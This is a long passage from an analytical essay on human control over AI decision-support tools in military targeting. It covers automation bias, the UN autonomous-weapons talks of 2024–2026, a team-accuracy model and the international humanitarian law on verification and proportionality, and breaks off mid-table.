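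Tracing can fail because different people hold different pieces of the knowledge. Suppose the developer knows that the software wrongly flags one unarmed person in ten as carrying a rifle, but has never heard of the valley where the patrol is walking. The commander knows that only one person in twenty there carries a rifle, but the supplier keeps the false-alarm rate secret. The gunner has been in the valley for a week and knows only what the screen shows. None of them can work out that a "rifle" flag is right about a third of the time. Tracing has still failed even if the gunner then correctly shoots a man who was attacking the patrol.

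A gunner can also understand the software perfectly but be under orders to clear each flag within two seconds. The tracing condition may be met, because somebody understands the system, but the gunner has no time to respond to a surrender or a bystander.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each target. The captain who switched his ship's defences to automatic in empty waters may satisfy both, if he understands the system and it stops when the situation changes. The account is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that human approval is the essence of control. It also leaves open whose reasons count when they conflict. Firing early protects the patrol but endangers a man who may be a goatherd, and a system could respond well to either concern while neglecting the other.

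### When approval becomes a formality

Amoroso and colleagues think people must play three roles in the use of weapons: catching the machine's failures, answering for the result, and acting as a moral agent in a decision about someone's life. In decision support they are most concerned about the first, which they call the "fail-safe" role. A human always takes the final decision, but someone who has no time to check an output, or no way to understand it, will not catch the failure. They illustrate this with two scenarios.

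The first is nuclear early warning. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some planners hope that AI can read the sensors faster, giving leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it would. High accuracy in tests does not show whether a given alarm is one of the rare mistakes. AI can also make errors that a human observer would easily avoid, and it is often hard to find out why it raised an alarm. With so much at stake, somebody would have to check every alarm, which could use up the time the software saved.

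As with the gunner's label, the arithmetic supports the paper's argument, because real launches are so rare that even a tiny false-alarm rate could make nearly every alarm false. However, people also have to check the warnings of older systems, so AI slows the process overall only if the extra time needed to verify its alarms exceeds the time saved by faster detection. That may be true of an opaque system, but the paper offers no measurements.

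In the second scenario, commanders create the time pressure themselves. The scenario relies on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call into the Israeli military's use of Lavender, Gospel and a third system in Gaza. The Israeli military has disputed their account. According to anonymous sources, analysts had to keep up with the machine's output, and their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. An analyst in this position has formal authority to reject a target, but careful work lowers his count, and he has almost no information that could justify a refusal.

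Amoroso and colleagues suggest several reasons why such an analyst would go along with the software. The recommendation is on his screen, but he would have to search for the evidence against it. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, so his own estimate tends to stay close to it. He can blame the software if he accepts bad advice, but the mistake is his if he wrongly overrides it. He may also copy superiors who treat its output leniently. These explanations draw on general psychology, and nobody tested them on the analysts in Gaza. The account of the incentives is more direct evidence, though it comes from anonymous sources.

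The paper then adapts a condition that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. Under the adapted version, people who use decision support must be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether what the software claims to have perceived is true
- form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them
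- filter its information and advice.

A gunner with a clear picture and a few seconds could do all four. A commander who receives a name because of a pattern in phone records probably couldn't do the first, unless the staff can show him evidence that doesn't come from the same software. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out some tools, including some that outperform the analysts they replace. Amoroso and colleagues would accept a slower war, since they think law and ethics require resisting the demand for speed.

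They propose three kinds of measure. Designers should build systems that produce understandable output, warn of likely over-reliance and slow the user down before high-stakes decisions. Commands should spell out who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach users to question the software as well as operate it, and correct beliefs they picked up from marketing. It should also address "selective adherence", the habit of accepting a recommendation only when it confirms what the user already thought. The paper's advice on design draws on a report by a NATO research group, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control over AI-based Systems*, by Draper and colleagues. The report's title indicates that military researchers also use the term "meaningful human control", and apply it to AI-based systems generally.

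Amoroso and colleagues would like a binding treaty on military AI that covers more than autonomous weapons. They do not expect one soon, so their second choice is to write the requirements into national doctrine and military manuals.

### A moratorium on AI in targeting

Human Rights Watch goes further. In June 2026 states held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, separate from the talks on autonomous weapons. For that meeting the organisation prepared a briefing, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which deals specifically with decision support. It joins the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States should also disclose at once what role AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had taken these steps:

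- Systems that contribute to the use of force must not rely on unreliable or inappropriate data, or on data that someone gathered in violation of human rights.
- People must have meaningful control over all systems in military operations. The speed and scale of those systems must stay within what their users can mentally handle.
- Life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice, and people must always deliberate and be informed when they decide to use force.
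- All systems must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states must be open about their use and effects.

Human Rights Watch bases this on three concerns. First, armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Second, the speed and number of attacks can make proper precautions impossible, and an army that has chosen a faster method should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse. Third, users defer to outputs whose weaknesses they can't see. The gunner can compare the word "rifle" with the picture, but someone who sees only a finished assessment may be applying the law to a wrong description.

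The moratorium's scope depends on how "as the basis for" is read. If the phrase covers any AI output that starts the process, Ukrainian units would have to switch off the automatic detection in Delta while Russian units continued to use theirs. If it covers only strikes that rest mainly on an AI output, a duty officer could keep using the red frames as long as he identified each soldier himself. The second reading is easier to defend, but it brings back the original problem of telling whether the officer really made the identification himself.

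### The Red Cross and the rules for autonomous weapons

The Red Cross has concentrated on autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states in August to keep the draft UN requirement for human judgement and control, and the practical measures attached to it. It also defended the requirements on testing and reliability as essential to meaningful human control, since a commander can't control a weapon whose behaviour he can't predict.

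The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it by the afternoon, and a weapon programmed at noon would not detect the change.

These proposals do not cover a tool that advises a gunner, but they would make such tools more important. If no weapon may select a person by itself, a human has to select every person soldiers attack, and that human will often have software advising them. How well such a rule protects civilians depends on how well those humans can judge.

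### What the UN expert group agreed

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The fullest statement on control is in the December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). Under that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States should put a human in charge of assessing the legal obligations and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and it should be possible to deactivate it in time.

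Two provisions in the GGE on LAWS draft would suit decision support just as well. Under them, states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", and provide understandable interfaces and training in what the system can and can't do. But they apply only to lethal autonomous weapons, which the draft describes as able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A headquarters program that ranks targets but does not act until a commander decides does not fit that description.

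The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the report's description covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target, and cause loss of life, without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the looser wording could bring in parts of a network that are not weapons. For example, a program that normally sends its analysis to a commander might count if it could also feed an autonomous drone, and states might then have to review its legality as part of a weapon. He adds that it is unclear whether the group intended this, and the chair told delegates that the meaning had not changed.

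According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also stated for the record that the text applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode might fall under the text even while a gunner fires it by hand. He also clarified a point that is a problem for the Pentagon's directive. A "specific group of targets" means a group identified by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and the system picks the individual objects, the system counts as autonomous. So the UN text may cover some decision support that is connected to a weapon, but it does not cover stand-alone software whose recommendations always go to a person.

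### Who resisted, and how 2026 ended

The wording on control was in dispute until the last day. Observers reported that the American delegation opposed the term "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a statement that evening, Türkiye referred to the text's phrase as "control and human judgment", which suggests that the request failed. If so, the difference matters because engineers can call an automatic cut-off a form of control.

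Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Russia accepted human control as an important element of compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide on its form and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

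In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The treaty's parties discussed whether to open negotiations at their review conference in Geneva in November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, but the conference did not reach consensus on the proposal.

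The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governmental experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. The new mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so even a binding agreement in 2028 might not cover most decision support.

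### Tests that an inspector could apply

One objection is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. An officer buying a targeting program, or a lawyer reviewing it, needs to know what would count as a failure. The tracking and tracing conditions don't help much by themselves, because neither person can learn from a manual how well a system responds to moral reasons.

Supporters can answer with the more concrete conditions. Human Rights Watch argues that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the necessary training, information, time and procedures. Amoroso and colleagues add the ability to check and filter what the software provides. These conditions come without pass marks, but an inspector could turn them into measurements:

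| Condition | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes available per decision, compared with the minutes a proper check takes | Targets arrive faster than people can check them |
| Evidence | Whether users can open the original image or report, and how often they do | Users see only a label and a score |
| Understanding | Whether users know the tool's error rates and its missing labels | Users take "90% accurate" to mean that nine flags in ten are right |
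| Likely effects | Whether users have information on nearby civilians from outside the tool | The only harm estimate comes from the tool that proposed the strike |
| Power to refuse | How often users refuse, what happens to them afterwards, and how many planted errors they catch | Refusing harms a career, or planted errors pass |

A commander can make some of these measurements before the first strike. Suppose that a proper check takes 15 minutes and that three analysts each work eight hours a day. They can check 96 targets a day. If the software nominates 300 a day and headquarters expects an answer on all of them, each target gets less than five minutes. The commander then needs more analysts or fewer nominations.

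Refusals are harder to interpret. If analysts approve 98 of 100 recommendations, they may be rubber-stamping, or the tool may be very good. The tool's error rate helps distinguish between these explanations. If independent checks show that 10 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, the analysts approved at least eight wrong ones. During an exercise, trainers can also insert recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the analysts refuse. This tests whether analysts use their power to refuse, which a written rule can't establish.

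The measurements make the demand usable, but someone still has to decide how many planted errors a user may miss and how long a proper check should take. The answers will differ between a gunner under fire and a commander with hours to decide, so supporters of meaningful human control end up with a standard that also varies with the situation. They can still require more than the Pentagon's directive does, because they would apply the tests to stand-alone software and require the results before anyone relies on it. A gunner may have only one second, so most of the testing has to happen before the patrol sets out. Trainers could show him surrendering men and tripods that the software has labelled "rifle", and record how often he fires.

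## The view that results matter more than human control

A trainer can count how often a gunner fires at tripods and how often the software labels a tripod "rifle". If the software makes fewer mistakes, people who judge a tool by its results would ask why the gunner should have the last word. Their main question is whether soldiers wrongly kill fewer people when they use the tool. They value human control where it prevents such deaths, and would give some of it up where it causes more.

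### How software could prevent wrongful deaths

Lucas Kunce, a US Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, has described how his team killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe. In another engagement he described, one of his Marines killed a young girl in a car that the unit had mistaken for a car bomb. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020), a paper by an Air Force officer at the Naval War College, uses both cases to argue that AI could make targeting more ethical.

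Thorne's argument depends on what soldiers can foresee. He follows the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that unforeseen evil may be acceptable in war but that soldiers must minimise the evil they can foresee. Software could help with distinction by identifying objects and showing who is in an area. It could help with proportionality by modelling a weapon's effects. A planner who learns that the blast will bring down the house next door can pick a smaller bomb. Such help also adds to the planner's duties, because he can no longer claim that he didn't foresee deaths in that house.

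In cities, the harm may be harder to trace. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes urban infrastructure as deeply interconnected. A strike on an electricity substation might stop the pumps that supply a hospital two kilometres away, and a tired planner could easily miss the connection. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare*, Greipl sees enormous opportunities for AI to reduce harm to civilians, well beyond checking whether an attack is lawful. She regrets that governments have preferred to invest in faster and more precise targeting. Lewis and Ilachinski's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) asks how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians, since most of the debate had been about keeping AI from being indiscriminate.

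Kunce's cases show what kinds of mistake a tool might prevent, but not how often it would succeed. The software could have saved the man with the shoe only if it had recognised a shoe in a moving hand before anyone fired. The girl's death is a harder case, because a correct "car" label would not have shown the Marines who was inside or why the car was approaching. ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) points out that new military technologies often come with promises of less civilian harm. The tool can help only if soldiers take notice of it, and the labels made no detectable difference to the 81 cadets whom Dobos and colleagues tested.

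Thorne considers a human analyst working with AI the best arrangement "at this time" and does not propose to remove the human. To move from this position to the view that results matter more than control, one needs a reason to think that a weapon can be acceptable with nobody watching it.

### Wood's argument about live control

The philosopher Nathan Wood offers such a reason in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), where he discusses weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He accepts that all weapons need meaningful human control, but denies that this requires anyone to supervise them during the attack. His argument has roughly five premises.

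1. People can control a device that does not respond to moral reasons. Wood sets his office thermostat to 72°F. If a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms comes to visit, the thermostat will not take account of him. Wood still controls it, and he is at fault if he forgets to turn it up.
2. Control does not have to last until the moment of harm. Soldiers plant anti-tank mines and fire long-range artillery, and few people think these weapons are inherently wrong because nobody can stop a shell in flight.
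3. Controlling a weapon does not mean controlling every outcome. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't choose where the fragments go, but he does control the grenade.
4. People can narrow what an autonomous weapon will do before they launch it. They can limit its range, ammunition and running time, choose the place and hour, and specify what its sensors must detect before it attacks.
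5. The people who launch it can know it well enough to foresee what it will probably do under those limits.

Wood concludes that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer. A careful commander keeps it away from farmland and building sites, or launches it at night when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Wood calls a requirement of direct control over every attack a "ban in disguise", because it would forbid this weapon and many automatic missile defences.

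The second and third premises are a strong reply to anyone who demands live approval of every strike. The thermostat example is less convincing against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because they apply that condition to people and machines together. They could say that Wood and his thermostat, as one system, failed to respond to the colleague's needs. Wood would call this a failure of duty rather than of control, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

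Wood's use of "control" helps the case of people who care mainly about results. He thinks that someone who fires blindly into the air has control of the gun but is using it with gross negligence. If so, control alone doesn't make a use of force acceptable, and one must still ask what harm the user could foresee. Wood would not say that only results matter. He treats control as a minimum condition, and his argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith and excludes weapons that learn in the field.

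Wood is also more worried about decision support than about some autonomous weapons. The commander with the anti-tank weapon has to think about bulldozers before launch, and the weapon then extends his will. An analyst who receives a recommendation first may simply defer to it and so hand his will over to the machine. Wood describes people in this position as "cogs in a machine, meat-robots pressing buttons", even though they make the final choice.

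One objection is that somebody also sets the parameters of a program that nominates targets, much as the commander sets limits for the weapon. Wood replies that the commander must think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas the analyst comes in only after the software has produced its answer. But a careless commander can skip that thinking, and an analyst can form his own view before looking at the recommendation. The difference therefore depends as much on how people use a system as on its type, and Wood accepts that design and training affect how much judgement people exercise when they use a decision-support tool. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", partly to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control, but someone would still have to show that the command was competent.

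### When a human check helps or hurts

Suppose that a soldier must decide whether a person is hostile or harmless. He makes up his mind, sees the tool's answer, and may then change his own. Call his accuracy alone h and the tool's accuracy a. Let b be the chance that he accepts wrong advice when he was right at first, and r the chance that he accepts correct advice when he was wrong at first. If he and the tool make their mistakes independently, then:

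team accuracy = h·a + h(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − h)a·r

The first term covers cases where the soldier and the system are both right. The second covers cases where the soldier is right and resists bad advice, and the third covers cases where he is initially wrong but accepts good advice. If both are wrong, they agree on the wrong answer and nothing corrects it.

This example uses invented values: h = 0.8, a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and r = 0.55. In 1,000 decisions, the soldier and the tool are both right 720 times. The soldier alone is right 80 times, and he keeps his answer in 72 of them. The tool alone is right 180 times, and he accepts its correction in 99. The team therefore makes 891 correct decisions, or 89.1%, which is far better than the soldier's 80% but slightly worse than the tool's 90%. It does worse than the tool because the soldier corrects 72 of the tool's mistakes but overrules it 81 times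 when it is right.

Each has a rough historical parallel. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch in 1983. In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread or overlooked their own system's correct data on an airliner and shot it down. Neither case can show whether human checks help on average.

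The result changes a good deal with the numbers:

| Situation | h | a | b | r | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 90% | 10% | 55% | 89.1% |
| Soldier accepts more of the good advice | 80% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 91.8% |
| Soldier defers readily | 80% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 92.2% |
| Same deferential soldier, but the tool does badly at dusk | 80% | 60% | 50% | 90% | 74.8% |
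| Excellent tool, soldier as in the starting case | 80% | 99% | 10% | 55% | 90.8% |

The last row best supports the results view. The tool alone would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the human check raises this to about 92. The dusk row shows the opposite danger, because the soldier would have done better without the tool.

A soldier who can't tell good advice from bad accepts both equally often, so b and r are equal. The formula reduces to h + r(a − h), which always lies between the soldier's accuracy and the tool's. To beat both, he must accept correct advice considerably more often than wrong advice. If he accepts everything, the team is exactly as accurate as the tool. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) treats a job that consists only of approving as a design failure. It cites the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy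 machine of the 1980s whose faulty software led to massive overdoses, and argues that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. The formula does not capture this last claim, but it is plausible because a commander who believes someone is checking may drop other safeguards.

Correlated mistakes make the human check less useful. A gunner and his software often look at the same blurred picture, so they may go wrong together. In the starting case, both were wrong in 20 of the 1,000 decisions. If that number were 80 and each were as accurate overall as before, the soldier would have only 20 chances to catch a mistake by the tool, and the team's accuracy would fall to 86.4%. Each extra decision on which both are wrong reduces the team's correct decisions by r − b, here 0.45. A scout who sees the figure from another side may therefore be a better check than a second person at the gunner's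 screen, even if the scout is no more accurate.

These figures also count every mistake equally, although shooting a harmless person is very different from missing an attacker. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people are hostile and 500 harmless, and that the soldier and the tool are each as accurate with one group as with the other. A force that acted on the tool alone would shoot 50 harmless people and miss 50 attackers. If it fired only when the soldier and the tool independently agreed that someone was hostile, it would shoot 10 harmless people and miss 140 attackers. Overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%, but the force would shoot 40 fewer harmless people. The missed attackers may kill members of the patrol or other civilians. So someone who judges by results has to decide whose deaths count and how much risk soldiers should accept, and could favour a human veto.

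### Results that nobody can measure

Outside an exercise, armed forces rarely know any of these numbers. After a strike on a suspected fighter, the best evidence about who he was may be the records that led to the strike. INSS's *Losing the Loop* warns that if people assess the effects of an attack through the same data systems that informed it, they infer the outcome instead of observing it. The tool may then look accurate only because nobody has independent evidence against it.

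Keating summarises a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" intelligence report about its cargo, which an analyst had produced with the help of AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. The episode shows that a check can still catch an error at a late stage, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many similar reports were right and how many were wrong but never discovered.

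Defenders of the results view can reply that nobody knows the gunner's accuracy in combat either, so not knowing the tool's accuracy is no reason to favour the human. That is a fair point, but a fault in shared software can affect every gunner who uses it on the same day, while the mistakes of separate gunners are more likely to differ. Armed forces therefore have reason to demand better evidence before they rely on the tool alone.

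Enemies will also try to make the tool fail, for example by disguising a rifle or learning which objects the software mislabels. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, machine-learning models give no warning when they fail in unfamiliar conditions and may keep producing confident outputs. A gunner who learned to defer when the tool was 90% accurate may therefore keep deferring when it is 60% accurate. The table shows this as a drop from 92.2% to 74.8%. Decoys fool people too, and new tests can catch some failures. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, question whether the Pentagon can properly evaluate AI models before it fields them.

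Soldiers who defer to software may also lose the skill to judge for themselves, which Dobos and colleagues discuss as "moral deskilling". If so, h would fall over the years, and a short trial would not reveal the decline.

### Is a person owed a human decision?

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if their results could be measured perfectly. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against these weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. Many people put the objection in terms of dignity. They say killing is so serious that the victim is owed a decision by another person who understands what a life is and could have chosen to spare it. They argue that a machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets can't make that kind of decision, however accurate it is.

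Decision support seems to meet this demand because a person decides, but the objection still applies when approval is a formality. If an analyst glances at a name for a few seconds and approves it, the victim has received very little of what he is owed under the objection.

One reply is that conventional war does not involve a judgement about each person killed either. An artillery crew may kill twenty soldiers without seeing any of them, and nobody asks whether each one deserved to be spared. Anyone who accepts artillery must explain why software is worse. A critic could answer that the artillery commander has at least judged the situation himself, but so has a commander who sets careful limits for an autonomous weapon.

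Another reply is based on what potential victims would choose. Suppose villagers could choose between soldiers who, after careful thought, wrongly kill ten of them each year and a system that wrongly kills two. Most would presumably choose the system, and it seems odd to defend their dignity by giving them the more dangerous option. Human decisions to kill don't always show respect either, since people also kill out of hatred or revenge.

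These replies are strong on wrongful deaths but weaker on the earlier case of the enemy soldier who walks away with his rifle slung. The law allows the gunner to shoot him. A tool that labels him an enemy is correct, and his death counts as a success in a score based on lawful targets. Only someone who could let him go can show restraint. A defender of the results view could count unnecessary lawful deaths as bad results too, but would then need a measure of when a death is unnecessary, which is close to asking for the gunner's judgement again.

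How much weight dignity deserves may depend on how many mistakes the human check adds. In the starting case, it added nine per 1,000 decisions, which some people might accept so that a human makes the decision. With the excellent tool, it added 82, and it is hard to tell the families of those extra victims that a human mistake was more respectful.

### Chapa's questions about failure

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing on these problems, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. One witness, Joseph Chapa, proposed asking whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails, and whether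 anyone can audit it.

A reviewer can start on these questions without knowing how accurate the system is in combat. Kropyva's artillery calculation uses a formula, so an officer can repeat it and find a mistake. A "rifle" label comes from statistical inference, so some labels will be wrong even when the software works as designed. The gunner can still compare the label with the figure on his screen, and investigators can do the same later if the system saved the video. It is worse when software picks a name out of phone records, because the commander can't see the failure, a person may die because of it, and afterwards there may be no reliable evidence of who he was.

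The humanitarian tools also differ from those that nominate targets in how they fail. If software wrongly marks a warehouse as a hospital, the army may hold fire and lose a military advantage, whereas patients may die if it makes the opposite error. A tool that can only add warnings to an existing list of protected sites is therefore safer than one that can also clear a building for attack. It can still cause harm if planners come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

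The Pentagon can defend a tool by its results only if someone collects them. An audit would need the original evidence, the software version, a record of what the user saw and did, a later check against an independent source, and staff. As of April 2026, the Pentagon office for responsible AI had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts planned in its strategy, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told government auditors that they were unlikely to fill the office's vacant posts during a reorganisation.

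## Does the law require a human to make the judgement?

A commander may have to defend a strike he ordered on a tool's recommendation even if he can't show how accurate the tool is. The law that applies to him is decades older than the software. Defenders of the American standard think this law is enough to govern decision support, while supporters of meaningful human control want more explicit rules.

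### The treaty rules

The central text is Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its articles contain most of the law on choosing targets, including the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions that bind the gunner:

- **Article 48.** The parties to a conflict must observe distinction at all times, for objects as well as people.
- **Article 51.** Attackers must not target civilians, except for such time as those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Indiscriminate attacks are also unlawful. Under the text that Crimes of War's *Protection of the civilian population* reproduces, they include attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
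- **Article 52.** An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian place, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, he must presume that it isn't.
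- **Article 57.** "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be excessive.

An attack can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful. The ICRC explains in a report on an expert meeting that incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Suppose a shepherd is walking past an enemy headquarters. His death might not be excessive compared with the value of the headquarters, but the attacker must still wait two minutes for him to pass if that is feasible.

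By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Israel are not parties, but they are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as legally required. CCDCOE's *Proportionality* describes the proportionality rule as part of customary law, and the ICRC notes that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes almost the same rule from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual.

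### Does the text call for a human?

None of these articles expressly requires a human to make each judgement. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl identifies "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few phrases that imply a human decision-maker. Otherwise, the requirement is mostly an assumption that experts widely share.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli quotes, thinks the whole body of law assumes that a human makes the judgement. Its rules need interpretation in every new situation, and they oblige combatants to consider deliberately the loss of life an attack may cause. On this view, an attack is unlawful if nobody has considered it in this way, even if it hits a lawful target.

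The opposing view is that the rules govern the attack and let the state choose how to make the judgements behind it. If a state's procedures reliably produce verified targets and proportionate attacks, it has done what the treaty requires. On this view, Article 57 refers to people because only people could plan an attack in 1977.

This dispute matters most for autonomous weapons. With decision support, a person always decides, so Article 57 applies to that person on either view. An analyst who approves a name after a glance has decided upon an attack. If he could feasibly have checked further, he has broken the rule on verification, even if the target later turns out to be lawful. The law therefore already forbids much of what critics call rubber-stamping, although it doesn't specify how long a check should take.

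### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a targeting decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. Facts discovered later don't count against the commander. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to destroy homes and other property across northern Norway because he believed Soviet forces were close behind. The pursuit never came, but a tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction was not criminal because he had relied on his judgement and the information he had (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*).

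The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia put the test more precisely in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander can therefore fail the test by not using information he had. For example, he might order a strike at dusk based on a labelling program's label, even though the program's test report warns of false alarms at dusk.

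For this reason, Trabucco and Larsen recommend in their report on Danish forces that commanders receive enough information about a tool's training, testing and risks. They also expect accurate software to raise the standard commanders are held to, because people will demand more certainty from those with better tools. Commanders may respond by adding checks that slow everything down, or they may assume that such an accurate tool needs no checking.

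### Relying on a tool that nobody can see inside

A commander may know a program's test results but not how it turns phone records into a name. One view is that he can still reasonably rely on it, because commanders have always relied on things they couldn't inspect. A soldier can fire a mortar without understanding Newtonian physics, as DiNapoli points out, and Kepler worked out how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. Extensive testing can likewise teach people how a program behaves even if they can't trace its calculations. A commander can't directly observe an analyst's thinking either, but he and his staff still evaluate the recommendation, often with a legal adviser, before he authorises anything.

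Trabucco and Larsen also set out the case against reliance. If nobody can trace an output, nobody can explain how the program reached it or confirm that the program worked as intended that time. The program may also present both the threat and the possible responses, and so influence what the commander regards as militarily necessary. A commander can ask an analyst why he suspects a particular house, and the analyst might admit that he has only one phone call to go on. A program that displays a name and "93%" gives the commander much less to question.

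The test results support relying on the program in general, but these objections are about a particular strike. A commander could reasonably use an opaque program to decide where his staff should look, but he needs other evidence before he attacks what they find. The amount of evidence he needs depends on the program's error rate in those conditions and on how much time he has.

Verification can make the gunner's label more reliable. With the invented numbers used earlier, a "rifle" flag was right about 32% of the time. Suppose a scout sees the figure from another side, is as accurate as the software, and makes his mistakes independently of it. If he also reports a rifle, the chance that the figure has one rises to about 81%. The law sets no percentage at which a target counts as verified, but Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

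To verify a name on a list, somebody must go back to the original records, find a source that doesn't depend on the program, and check that the information is still current and that the person is a lawful target. "Associated with a fighter" could describe the fighter's cousin. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes that an operator should be able to explain what data the system uses, why it flagged this target and what it tends to confuse, such as a weapon and a shovel. The operator should also have enough time, and be free to reject a high-confidence recommendation even on a "gut feeling", which can be a good enough reason to hold fire and look again, though it would be a poor reason to attack someone.

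The duty to question a tool continues after its purchase. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must disregard a system's outputs if they are consistently wrong, even if his superiors have ordered him to use it. He should stop using it as soon as he has reasonable doubt about its reliability. In practice, he will have such doubts only if somebody tells him about the mistakes.

### What software can compute about proportionality

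Suppose that enemy troops store mortar ammunition in a house, and a commander is considering bombing it. Three other houses stand nearby. A program estimates how many people are in each and how likely the blast is to collapse it. Assume that everyone in a collapsed house dies and that the houses collapse independently of one another. All the numbers are invented.

| House | People inside | Chance of collapse | Expected deaths |
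|---|---|---|---|
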